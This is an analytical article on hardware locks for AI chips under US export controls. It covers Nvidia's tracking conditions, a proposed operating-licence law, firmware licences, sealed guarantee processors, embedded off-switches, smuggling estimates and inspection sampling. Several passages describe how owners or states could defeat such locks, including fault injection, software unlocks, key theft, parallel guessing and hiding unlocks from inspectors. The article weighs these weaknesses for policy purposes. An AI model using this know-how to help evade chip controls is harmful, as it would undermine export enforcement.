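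### Nvidia's conditions for overseas cloud companies

Without waiting for the Act, Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require some AI-focused cloud companies outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service. The service is meant to confirm which chips these companies have, and where, for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. It is creating the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive and the board, according to TechRadar.

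This makes it harder for the industry to argue that tracking is unworkable, since its largest member now requires it of customers. But a dishonest customer might still be able to defeat the tracking. Huizenga's text would require "secure" software or firmware, and Fleet Intelligence may or may not qualify, depending on whether the GPU itself signs the timed reply. Commerce would have to check this before accepting the service as a way to comply.

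The conditions are also narrower than the Act. They cover a class of customers that Nvidia chose, and Nvidia can change the conditions. The Act would apply to every exporter of covered chips, including AMD, and violators would face penalties under US export law.

Neither one covers customers who use the chips without moving them. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia whose GPUs would pass every location check. BIS has begun to regulate this separately. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed licences for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. An operator can also need a licence to start serving such a company with chips it already has. Nvidia says it is applying these rules,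 and it supports legislation to give them a firmer legal basis. The rules depend on knowing who the customer is, and no lock on the chip provides that information.

### Foster's operating licence

The Chip Security Act would let officials find out that a chip had gone missing, but not switch it off. Foster plans to go further with a 2027 bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor and make each processor verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae.

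Foster has been working towards this since at least May 2025, when Reuters reported that he was preparing a bill to give Commerce six months to write rules on tracking chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* covered the same plan, which also included preventing unlicensed chips from starting. In a talk that month, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025), he proposed licences that expire after a set time and international cooperation on issuing them.

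Such a law would rely on locks much more than any current rule does. If a location check fails, officials can no longer rely on the chip's reported location, but they can still send an inspector or block further sales to the customer. If an owner defeats an operating licence, however, the chip works without it. Nvidia would also have to build and maintain the kind of control it campaigned against in 2025 and Huizenga's text avoids requiring.

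## Could a chip refuse to run without permission?

Foster's planned operating licence would work only if a chip without one stopped running. Intel already sells a similar system, Intel On Demand, which keeps some functions of a processor locked until the customer buys a licence for them, as O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). If someone breaks that lock, Intel loses a sale. A government's licence would have to control the whole chip and withstand attacks by an owner with a laboratory.

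CNAS proposes a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from running unless its firmware was valid and up to date. Where the rules required a licence, the chip would also need a current one specific to it. The maker or a regulator would issue the licences and renew them periodically.

Anti-rollback can't make an unwilling owner replace flawed firmware, but compulsory licence renewal would. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest putting a minimum firmware version in each licence, so that the chip stops unless the owner updates. This fails if the flaw in the old firmware also lets the owner skip the licence check.

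CNAS expects the protection to improve in stages. First, a firmware update could add a simple licence to exported chips. Chipmakers could then make the hardware tamper-evident, and later generations could come closer to being tamper-proof. Other researchers have since worked out more detailed designs.

### One cycle of an offline licence

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that needs only a firmware update. A licence is a small file signed by the regulator. It names one chip, has its own serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because its owner can request licences by email and load them by hand.

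The example licence in the paper allows 10^15 cycles. At the A100's top speed of 1,410 MHz, that would last

10^15 ÷ (1,410 million × 86,400) = 8.2 days

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. One cycle goes like this:

1. The chip starts, checks its firmware in the usual way, and looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the allowance is a sensible amount. It then checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
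3. If any check fails, the chip reports that it has no licence and refuses to compute.
4. If they all pass, the chip permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The chip works normally while the meter counts down.
6. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The record in step 4 prevents an owner from using a licence twice, so it has to be stored where the owner can't rewrite it. Petrie suggests using spare fuses, as an anti-rollback counter does, but guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them left. With 100 fuses and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last 18 days on average. The chip also loses any unused allowance when it loses power, so every restart uses up another fuse. Longer licences would use fewer fuses, but if a regulator stopped issuing licences in an emergency, the chips would take longer to stop.

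A chip with no spare fuses could generate a random number each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it, much as in attestation.

Counting cycles is simpler than detecting mining, as Nvidia's limiter had to, because the chip doesn't need to recognise what kind of work it is doing. But an owner could save up licences and keep running the chip after the regulator stopped issuing them. To prevent this, the regulator could ask for signed evidence that a chip had used its last licence before issuing another.

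The design assumes that the chip runs only firmware containing the licence check, so it leaves open all five routes past signed firmware. It also adds a second key to protect, since anyone who stole the regulator's key could issue unlimited licences. Owners of chips already sold could keep their old firmware. Petrie suggests making the update compulsory if the law allows it, or else a condition of the warranty or future purchases.

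Petrie accepts that physical attacks could defeat the licence, but expects them to be expensive and difficult to repeat on thousands of chips. The 2026 unlocks of the CMP 170HX only partly support this. Kate's fault attack needed physical work on every card, but hobbyists turned Pry's method into a free program.

### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would move the check out of the AI chip's own firmware. Each chip would share a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small separate computer that monitors the chip and can stop it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo calling for work on the idea, set a demanding requirement that nobody be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated tampering, without permanently disabling the chip.

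Because the guarantee processor is simple, its designers could publish the whole design for inspection without revealing how the AI chip works. The processor could report facts about the chip's use or enforce rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that the guarantee processor will block the chip unless the owner installs new firmware every three months.

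The guarantee processor can enforce a rule only if it has reliable information about what the chip is doing. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour putting it on the path of data into and out of the chip, for example in the network card that connects a server to others. There, it could limit the size of a training run without restricting smaller jobs.

To do this, each guarantee processor would count its own chip's operations and attach the count to everything the chip sends. It would also keep a separate count for every chip whose work had contributed to the data, because a single running total would include some work twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If the first chip added the incoming total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000, even though the two chips had done only 3,000 operations.

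An owner might also get around a limit on operations by stopping at the limit, saving the partly trained model and loading it again as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest a delay before a chip can use outside data. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a delay of three months, a training run of 10^27 operations would need ten stages, and the delays alone would add up to more than two years.

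The enclosure is meant to stop the owner from disconnecting the guarantee processor. One design has a fine conductive mesh in its walls and measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone drills through it. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, unusual temperatures and disturbances in the power supply, and a battery keeps them working while the chip is unplugged. If any sensor detects tampering, the enclosure erases the secret keys. It could also destroy the chip with a high voltage or by igniting a thin layer of reactive particles on the chip's surface.

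A tamper-evident enclosure may be enough for a system that only reports how a chip is used, because inspectors can discover tampering later. A system that enforces rules has to disable the chip when someone tampers with it, since an owner who didn't mind being caught could otherwise open the enclosure and keep using the chip.

AI chips are difficult to enclose. Much of the research on tampering concerns smart cards and other low-power chips, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, whereas an Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat that the enclosure must let out. Repairs are also a problem, because a secure enclosure should be impossible to reopen. If each chip has a 2% chance of failing in a given year, a sealed enclosure with eight chips has a 15% chance of containing a failed one by the end of the year, and one with 72 chips, the number in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, has a 77% chance. The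 operator could include spare chips, but would have to pay for them.

FlexHEGs are designed on the assumption that nobody can open the enclosure, or feed the guarantee processor false information, without triggering the response. If that assumption holds, they largely prevent fault injection. The other four routes remain possible because the guarantee processor has its own keys, checking code and updatable firmware. A small, published design should have fewer bugs than a GPU's firmware, but it could still have some.

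The assumption is doubtful if the attacker is a state. A few security devices from IBM and a company called Private Machines have the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard, and nobody has publicly broken the current ones. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available, and say the cost per device is hard to estimate. This level of protection falls well short of the memo's original standard.

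### Thousands of checks inside the die

The firmware licence and the guarantee processor each put the check in one place. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block does an essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops when its allowance runs out.

Every block needs its own licence. It starts with an allowance of zero and generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever authorises its use. The authoriser signs the number and returns it. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. The chip stops when the allowance runs out and no new licence arrives, so it doesn't need a shutdown command, which an owner could block by disconnecting the chip.

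A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking the signature. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would use at most

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

of that number. The maker builds the public key into the circuit, and the blocks run no firmware. This closes two of the five routes, since there is no approved code to exploit and no old version to reinstall. An attacker could still steal the authoriser's key, find a mistake in the checking circuit, or use fault injection. As with a boot ROM, the maker couldn't correct such a mistake after the sale.

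### Do a thousand checks take a thousand times as long?

The case for so many blocks is that an attacker has to defeat each one. If each block takes an hour, a chip with a thousand blocks takes a thousand hours, or about six weeks. Petrie wants to prevent anyone from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. At that rate, unlocking 10,000 chips would take one machine over 1,100 years.

This calculation is right only if the blocks fail independently. Suppose a disturbance in the power supply has a 1% chance of getting past a block. If the blocks are independent, the chance of getting past ten at once is one in 10^20. If they are identical and all react the same way, the chance of getting past a thousand is still 1%. Real blocks would be somewhere in between, depending on what they share.

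| What the blocks share | How they could fail together | Defence in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Authoriser's key | A thief can sign licences for all of them | Several parties must sign, and different batches of chips have different keys |
| Circuit design | Every copy has the same mistake | Several designs with different cryptography |
| Power supply | One disturbance reaches many blocks | Checks at random times, and circuits that detect disturbances |
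| Voltage source for recording used licences | Blocks that can't record a licence may accept it again | Other blocks that use random numbers and need no record |

The voltage source matters only for a variant of the block that doesn't rely on random-number generators. This variant counts licences in antifuses, which are bits that a high voltage permanently connects, and several blocks would probably share a source for that voltage.

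These defences are sensible, but an attacker's work doesn't grow in proportion to the number of blocks. If a chip has 10,000 blocks in four designs, an attacker who relies on design mistakes has to find only four mistakes, one per design. Some attacks can also run on many blocks at once. Another variant avoids cryptography and requires 50 bits of a stored secret at a time. Petrie estimates that after five years, when past licences have revealed half the secret, guessing an answer would take about a year at one guess per second. But all the blocks could test guesses at the same time, so unlocking a thousand blocks would not take a thousand times as long as unlocking one.

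An attacker may not need to defeat every block either. GPUs can work with some of their SMs switched off, as the CMP 170HX does with 58 of its 128. An owner might unlock and use only part of the chip, unless the maker also put blocks in the circuits that all the SMs share.

Having many blocks therefore protects best against someone who edits the circuits one at a time, since each edit takes work and might ruin the chip. It does little against a stolen key or a shared mistake, which caused some of the worst failures of earlier locks, including MSI's leaked keys and the flaw in the Tegra X1's boot ROM.

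Rules about groups of chips have the opposite weakness. O'Gara and colleagues discuss limiting how many chips can exchange data at high speed, which would hinder large training runs without stopping smaller ones. An owner who defeated the limit on a few chips could use them as bridges between permitted groups without tampering with the rest.

### What exists so far

All of these were still proposals when their authors described them, although some of the parts exist.

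| Design | What exists | Authors' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence | A design | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a more robust version |
| CNAS's security module | Some of the parts, on current chips | 18 months to 4 years of work by leading firms |
| FlexHEG | A prototype that measures a chip's power use | $10 million to $100 million for development outside the chip companies, with a tamper-evident enclosure in 1 to 3 years |
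| Embedded off-switch | A design | Under 1% of the die, with no completion date |

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all the leading designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the makers start serious work. By these estimates, hardware built into the chip would miss their report's target of large-scale deployment by 2027, so they also look for parts that operators could add to existing servers, such as a modified network card. They estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to AI chips would take 2 to 10 person-years, and designing an open guarantee processor another 10 to 40.

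O'Gara and colleagues drew on an August 2024 workshop for researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They treat feasibility as an open question and call for tests of chips' existing security features, which makers designed for purposes other than restraining the owner. They also note that some tools for examining and altering chips, such as electron microscopes and focused ion beams, are getting cheaper.

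O'Gara and colleagues say short product cycles might help, because attackers have to start again if each new generation fixes the last one's flaws. This protects only the new chips. The CMP 170HX was five years old when owners unlocked it, and it can still run large AI models.

The people behind these proposals overlap a good deal, so their agreement that such locks are feasible is not independent confirmation. In addition to his own two designs, Petrie co-wrote both flexHEG reports and the paper by O'Gara and colleagues. Aarne also worked on the CNAS report.

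### When a licensed chip stops anyway

An operating licence can also stop a chip whose owner has done nothing wrong. Suppose a sealed enclosure gives a false alarm once every 100 years on average. A data centre with 100,000 of these enclosures would have about 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. The operator would lose time with each one, and would also lose the chip if the enclosure destroyed it instead of only erasing its keys. Mistakes in an embedded security block could also stop a chip with a valid licence.

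If someone destroyed every copy of the authoriser's keys, all the chips with embedded blocks would stop for good once their allowances ran out, because the maker can't change the public key in the circuit. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several countries or regions, licences that last for days, and emergency delivery by satellite or on a storage device. The chip also has to send out about 10 kB of random numbers for each renewal, and operators who keep their data centres disconnected from the internet may object to letting any data out.

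Petrie and Aarne describe a possible safeguard, a slower mode of operation that no authority could revoke. Its speed would be hard to choose, because owners could ignore the regulator if the mode were too fast, and a mode that was too slow would be little better than switching the chip off. Nobody could fix a security flaw in this mode without the owner's cooperation.

### Would anyone buy one?

Buyers who don't want a foreign licence on their chips may look for another supplier. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, report that France's AI Commission criticised President Biden's executive order on AI for reinforcing American dominance. They also expect countries with young AI industries, such as the United Arab Emirates and South Korea, to be wary of a US-led regime. If an ally such as France objected to a reporting rule, it would probably object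 more strongly to an American licence that could stop its computers.

CNAS replies that broad export controls already drive customers away, and that a reliable lock might let the US approve sales it would otherwise forbid. It suggests that the Commerce Department promise chipmakers access to certain markets if they build in the security features. Locked chips are a good offer to a country that can't buy the chips at all, but a country that can already buy them without a lock gains nothing unless it expects to lose that access.

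The sellers' position is stronger if the few countries that supply the most advanced chips all adopt the same requirement, since buyers would have few alternatives. But Petrie and colleagues concede that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave the arrangement by making them without the lock. China is the most obvious candidate, and Huawei already designs AI chips there.

### Is an expiring licence a kill switch?

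Nvidia publicly rejected kill switches in 2025, after Chinese regulators questioned it about the H20, and warned that hackers could exploit them. An expiring licence differs from a remote kill switch because the chip keeps working until its allowance runs out, and there is no "off" command for an intruder to forge. The flexHEG design also keeps the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. But a government that controls renewals can still stop a chip within days or weeks, and could do so in a trade dispute as easily as after a case of smuggling. For a Chinese buyer, the practical difference is small. Nvidia's warning also still applies, mainly to the organisation that issues the licences, because an intruder who disabled it could stop far more chips than one who broke into a data centre.

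The firmware licence is designed so that a maker could add it to chips already sold by signing an update. An owner could refuse the update, but would find it hard to check what a closed firmware file contained before installing it. Foreign customers therefore have to trust that Nvidia is right when it says its chips have no kill switch, and that neither Nvidia nor the US government will add one later.

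People in the US have reasons to object too. An agency that licensed AI chips could learn who was using them and for what, and could decide which companies' chips kept running. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a backdoor that let government agencies listen to voice messages. Worries about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use.

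The legal limits on such an agency are also uncertain. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple help it get into a suspected terrorist's iPhone, and Apple resisted in court. Bernabei and colleagues point out that the court never decided whether the government could force a company to comply, because the FBI hired someone else to break into the phone before the dispute was heard.

O'Gara and colleagues would limit the controls to the most powerful AI chips and collect as little information as possible. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system would have significant potential for abuse. They argue that flexHEGs that only report would give states no new power to coerce, and that several major states should have to approve each system that enforces rules.

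### Splitting control among key-holders

A chip can require signatures from several parties before it accepts a licence or a firmware update. It checks each signature and accepts once k of the n key-holders have signed. Someone who steals fewer than k keys can't approve anything. The effects of choosing different values of k with five holders are as follows.

| Signatures required | Who can approve a licence | Who can stop chips by refusing to sign |
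|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Any one holder | Only all five together |
| 3 of 5 | Any three | Any three |
| 5 of 5 | Only all five together | Any one holder |

If approval requires signatures from k of n keyholders, any n − k + 1 of them can block it. Blocking a firmware update leaves the chip running as before, but blocking a licence renewal stops it. Requiring everyone's signature would therefore give every holder a kill switch. A majority rule avoids both this and the opposite extreme, where one signature is enough. Petrie and Aarne also suggest different thresholds for different kinds of update, and the same idea could make routine renewals easy to approve and new restrictions hard.

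Splitting the licence keys achieves little if one company can still replace the firmware. In the firmware design, the regulators' public keys are in a file that only the maker signs, so the maker could substitute other keys, or a government could order it to. FlexHEGs avoid this by requiring several signatures for firmware updates too. Embedded blocks avoid it by building the keys into the circuit, but the key-holders then have to trust the factory. Petrie proposes taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips to check that they match the design.

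The key holders also have to be independent of one another. China would presumably want its own key before relying on such chips, but if any three of the five keys are enough to approve a rule, one key can neither approve a rule nor block one. If three of the other holders are close US allies, the US could still stop China's chips by persuading them to withhold their signatures.

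## How much would a defeated lock matter?

Defeating the lock on one GPU improves only that GPU. To change what a company or country can do with AI, someone has to defeat the lock on thousands of chips and then get those chips to work together. How hard that is depends first on whether the attack is a program anyone can copy or a process that takes labour on every chip.

### The cost of the next chip

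The cost of unlocking many chips has two parts:

total cost = cost of finding the attack + number of chips × cost of unlocking each one

Nearly all the effort in a software attack such as Pry's goes into developing it. Kate's fuse attack also required substantial work on each card, between one and 48 hours on the bench.

Suppose an organisation wants to unlock 10,000 cards in Kate's way. That is about the size of the largest smuggled shipments, according to Erich Grunewald, a compute-governance researcher whom Transformer interviewed. If each card takes 24 hours and the organisation has 100 benches, the work takes

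10,000 × 24 ÷ 100 = 2,400 hours, or 100 days

At one hour a card it would take about four days, and at 48 hours a card, 200 days.

Labour costs $120 per card if a technician on $50 an hour can watch ten benches at once, or $1,200 with one technician per bench. Even the higher figure is less than the roughly $3,000 that an 8 GB card cost by November 2026. The physical work slows an operation of this size and makes it harder to hide, but the labour cost alone probably wouldn't stop it.

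The failure rate is harder to predict. One of Kate's ten cards fell short of 80 GB, and with a sample that small, the true share of such cards could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

### From 10,000 cards to a cluster

Unlocked cards are much better suited to running AI models than to training them, mostly because their connections are slow. In the benchmark in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, each card did 171 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, but could exchange data with its host computer at only about 1 GB/s.

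Suppose 1,000 of these cards train a model with 3 billion parameters. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 48 GB, so each unlocked card can hold a full copy. In each step the cards share 4 million tokens of text, 4,000 per card. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the arithmetic takes

6 × 3 billion × 4,000 ÷ 171 trillion = 0.42 seconds

The cards must then combine their results. At two bytes per parameter, the update is 6 GB. With the usual method, each card sends and receives about twice that, or 12 GB. At 1 GB/s this takes 12 seconds, so the cards would spend about 97% of the time waiting. With an A100's 31.5 GB/s connection to its host, and a network that could keep up, the exchange would take 0.4 seconds.

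An operator could reduce the waiting by exchanging results less often. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. One such project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its computers once every 38 minutes. At that interval, a 12-second exchange would take about 0.5% of the time. Nobody yet knows whether these methods can produce models as good as the best ones trained in ordinary data centres, but slow links are a weaker safeguard than they used to be.

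Running models needs far less communication. Eight unlocked cards can run a model with 744 billion parameters by themselves, so 10,000 cards could run 1,250 copies without any fast network between the servers.

Memory errors become more frequent as a cluster grows. If each card had one harmful error a year, a job that used all 10,000 cards would have one about every 53 minutes. Error correction would catch most of them, but the software unlock leaves error correction off, and Kate hasn't tested it. The memory also varies. DonanımHaber reports that cards with SK Hynix memory were more stable at 64 GB than cards with Samsung memory were at 80 GB. An operator would have to test every card for days, then discard the unreliable ones or use less of their memory.

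Maintenance would be a continuing problem. Every server would need the modified driver, and the operator would have to adapt it whenever new AI software required a later driver version. If 5% of 10,000 cards failed each year, the operator would need 500 second-hand replacements a year. Power is less of an obstacle. At their rated 250 watts each, the 10,000 cards would draw 2.5 megawatts, plus whatever the host computers and cooling need.

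### How many cards could anyone unlock?

Nvidia hasn't published sales figures for the CMP 170HX, but its accounts set a rough limit. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* (2022) gives revenue of $550 million from all its mining cards in the year to 30 January 2022, and almost none the year before. If all that money had come from CMP 170HX cards at $4,300 each, Nvidia would have sold

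$550 million ÷ $4,300 = about 128,000 cards

The real number must be far lower, because the range included several other models. TechPowerUp also gives the card's release date as 1 September 2021, so only sales from the last two quarters of Nvidia's fiscal year could include it. Mining cards brought in $105 million and $24 million in those quarters, and the same division applied to that $129 million gives 30,000 cards.

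Even that isn't a strict maximum. The $4,300 was the price at a retailer in Dubai, which had 238 cards in stock according to Tom's Hardware, and Nvidia would have received less. At $2,500 a card, $129 million would represent about 52,000 cards. Nvidia may also have sold some after January 2022, but some of the $129 million certainly came from other models. A total in the tens of thousands is plausible.

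Researchers convert these cards into H100 equivalents to compare them with newer chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) divides a chip's rated speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's, so 400 A100s count as 126 H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same method but warns against relying on operations per second alone.

The CMP 170HX shows why. Its 8-bit arithmetic stays slow after the software unlock, so the standard conversion makes the card look almost worthless, even though its 16-bit arithmetic is useful. The table gives figures for both.

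| Basis for the conversion | H100 equivalents per card | 30,000 cards | 128,000 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed measured after the software unlock | 0.02 | 700 | 2,800 |
| 16-bit peak speed with 70 SMs | 0.20 | 6,100 | 26,000 |
| 16-bit peak speed with 126 SMs | 0.37 | 11,000 | 47,000 |

None of these figures accounts for the slow links or the missing error correction, so they overstate how useful the card would be in a cluster.

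### Compared with smuggling

Researchers have made three main public estimates of how many AI chips smugglers have taken into China.

Grunewald and Tim Fist made the first estimate in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). They extrapolated from known cases and found 132 online listings for controlled chips in China. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk extended their estimate to 2025.

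Epoch AI blended two estimates of how much computing power had left the legal supply chain. The first started with the chips that indictments and journalists say were diverted, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, giving a median of about 530,000 H100 equivalents. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handled, giving a median of about 700,000.

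| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, as Epoch AI reports it | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates are not fully independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI based its count of sellers on CNAS's method. Trade records provide a separate indication. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

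Unlocked mining cards would add little to this. If Kate's method worked on 30,000 cards and every one went to China, they would add 11,000 H100 equivalents, or less than 2% of Epoch AI's central estimate. Even the impossible figure of 128,000 cards would add only 7%. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, or about 11,000 every half day.

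Smugglers also have little need to defeat locks at present, because they can get full-speed chips. CNAS describes how they buy through shell companies and label shipments as tea or toys. It estimates that the profits from just three reported cases came to about $140 million, while the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency responsible for stopping them, had $55 million a year to enforce export controls.

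A defeated lock would matter much more on a chip that Nvidia sold in large numbers. Epoch AI puts China's legal imports of the H20 before the April 2025 restriction at almost $18 billion, or about 220,000 H100 equivalents. The H100 scores 6.7 times as high as the H20 on the measure that US export rules use, so those imports amount to roughly 1.5 million chips. If someone could restore all of them to an H100's speed, China would gain about 1.25 million H100 equivalents, nearly twice Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling.

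Nobody has published a way to do this, and faulty parts would reduce the gain. But the example shows how much the kind of attack matters. Owners could apply a software unlock to the whole stock within weeks, while a physical unlock that took 24 hours per chip would occupy 100 benches for 40 years.

### Three kinds of adversary

Ansari argues that designers should stop treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property and ask whom a lock has to withstand. He distinguishes three adversaries.

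Commercial firms trying to avoid licence fees or reporting mostly look for weak firmware checks or disguise their workloads. Ansari thinks existing techniques such as signed firmware can counter these methods in principle. Well-resourced groups outside government can also disturb a chip's power supply or work out its secrets from its electrical signals. States can open a chip and edit its circuits with an ion beam, or put a backdoor into the design before the factory makes the chip.

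He thinks defeating the lock should cost firms and other non-state groups more than complying with the rule, and an attack by a state should leave evidence that inspectors can find later.

Ansari also argues that physical attacks by states do not scale, because editing or probing thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible. This is convincing for ion beams, which need expensive machines and can ruin the chip, but less so for disturbances to the power supply, which he places within reach of non-state groups. The 100-bench example suggests that such a group could attack thousands of chips in a few months. A backdoor in the design scales better still, since every chip in the production run has it.

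The three categories are better at describing who can find an attack than who can use one. Pry is a university researcher, but within weeks of his paper, people with no special skills were running the unlock. A designer who expects to face only commercial firms should therefore assume that those firms will eventually get any software a stronger attacker publishes.

Ansari doubts that some proposed locks leave enough room for their own defences. He thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight budget for each security block in Petrie's embedded off-switch once designers add smart-card protections against power disturbances and electrical eavesdropping. A single sealed enclosure can have stronger defences because it has only one boundary to protect.

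His model for dealing with states is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency compares countries' declared stocks with what its inspectors find, and also uses cameras, satellite images and environmental samples. A country can still cheat, but it risks leaving traces. Chips are harder to police because they aren't radioactive, so border detectors can't pick them up. The IAEA also depends on the consent of the countries it inspects.

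### What a sample of 300 can find

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. If 1% of a country's chips are altered and inspectors choose 300 at random, the chance that they miss every altered one is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − 0.99^300 = 95%

Inspecting a sample of 300 chips works about as well for a total of a million as for 10,000. The chance of finding an altered chip depends mainly on what share have been altered and whether inspectors would recognise one.

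| Altered chips | Inspectors recognise one | Chance that 300 checks find any |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Always | 95% |
| 1% | Half the time | 78% |
| 0.1% | Always | 26% |
| 1%, all at an undeclared site | Always | 0% |

To get back to 95% when only 0.1% are altered, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 chips.

The sample also has to be random across the whole country. If all the altered chips are in one of 100 data centres and inspectors visit ten, they have at most a 10% chance of finding any, however many chips they check at each site.

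Hidden chips are probably the most serious weakness. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. The other 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's model allows for none of them having been diverted. But inspecting a sample of the 86,000 couldn't show whether the others were diverted, so inspectors need a reliable count of the chips before they can learn much from a sample.

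Inspections can also miss smuggling. One broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips was large enough that Nvidia staff had to visit to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI counts those chips among the ones smuggled into China, so the visit apparently didn't prevent the smuggling.

Kate's attack leaves marks on the circuit board and permanently blown fuses. The software unlock is the easiest attack to copy and the hardest for inspectors to detect, because it leaves neither trace and an owner can reverse it before a scheduled visit. Short-notice visits would help, and inspectors could take some chips apart in a laboratory. Ansari cites a framework for auditing AI companies that includes both measures, but its designers say that such thorough checks aren't yet feasible.

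### The adversary the lock is for

A sceptic can accept all of this and still think hardware locks are a mistake, because they work worst against the adversary they were built for. A government mainly needs a lock when the chips belong to somebody beyond the reach of its laws, most likely a rival state or a firm that the state protects. Such a state has the resources to attack the lock and can keep its success secret. It can also refuse to admit inspectors, which makes tamper evidence useless. On this view, locks work best against people whom other measures would restrain anyway.

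Such a lock could even do harm. If the US approved the sale of 100,000 chips only because they were locked, a buyer that defeated the lock would have unrestricted chips it couldn't otherwise have bought. Ansari warns that overconfidence in weak mechanisms could also delay the development of better ones.

The usual answer is that even a lock that eventually fails can delay a state, make it spend more money and make its efforts harder to hide. Each of these effects helps in some circumstances.

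Even a temporary lock is valuable because the supply of computing power is growing so fast. Epoch AI finds that the total computing capacity of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. At that rate, if a lock holds for 18 months, the capacity sold each quarter will have quadrupled by the time it fails, so the unlocked chips' capacity will be only a quarter as large relative to new supply as it was at the start. This delay helps a government stay ahead of a rival, but it is less useful for denying the rival a particular capability, because better algorithms let the same chips do more each year.

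Cost is a weaker deterrent. One case in Epoch AI's database involved 5,600 H100s, which cost $140 million at the manufacturer's price, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times as much, so buyers in China already pay an extra $12,500 to $25,000 per chip. If unlocking an H100 took $120 to $1,200 of labour, as in the earlier example, that would deter few of them. An attack that ruined many chips would deter more. At $50,000 a chip, losing one in three adds $25,000 to the cost of each surviving chip. A state might pay even that, but most companies would look for another source.

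The risk of detection matters most to a buyer who wants more chips later. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of smuggled computing power, though it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. It also notes that catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. If inspections or missing location reports reveal that a customer has altered its chips, the supplier can stop selling to that customer and its distributors. But the threat of being cut off does little to deter a state that already has the chips it needs or can make its own.

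All three answers fail together if a state finds a software flaw and keeps it secret. The state could then unlock every chip of that model at once, at almost no cost per chip and without leaving a mark. The exporting government might keep approving sales, believing the lock still worked. To guard against this, the government would have to export no more chips than it could tolerate if every lock failed, and it could have sold that many without a lock.
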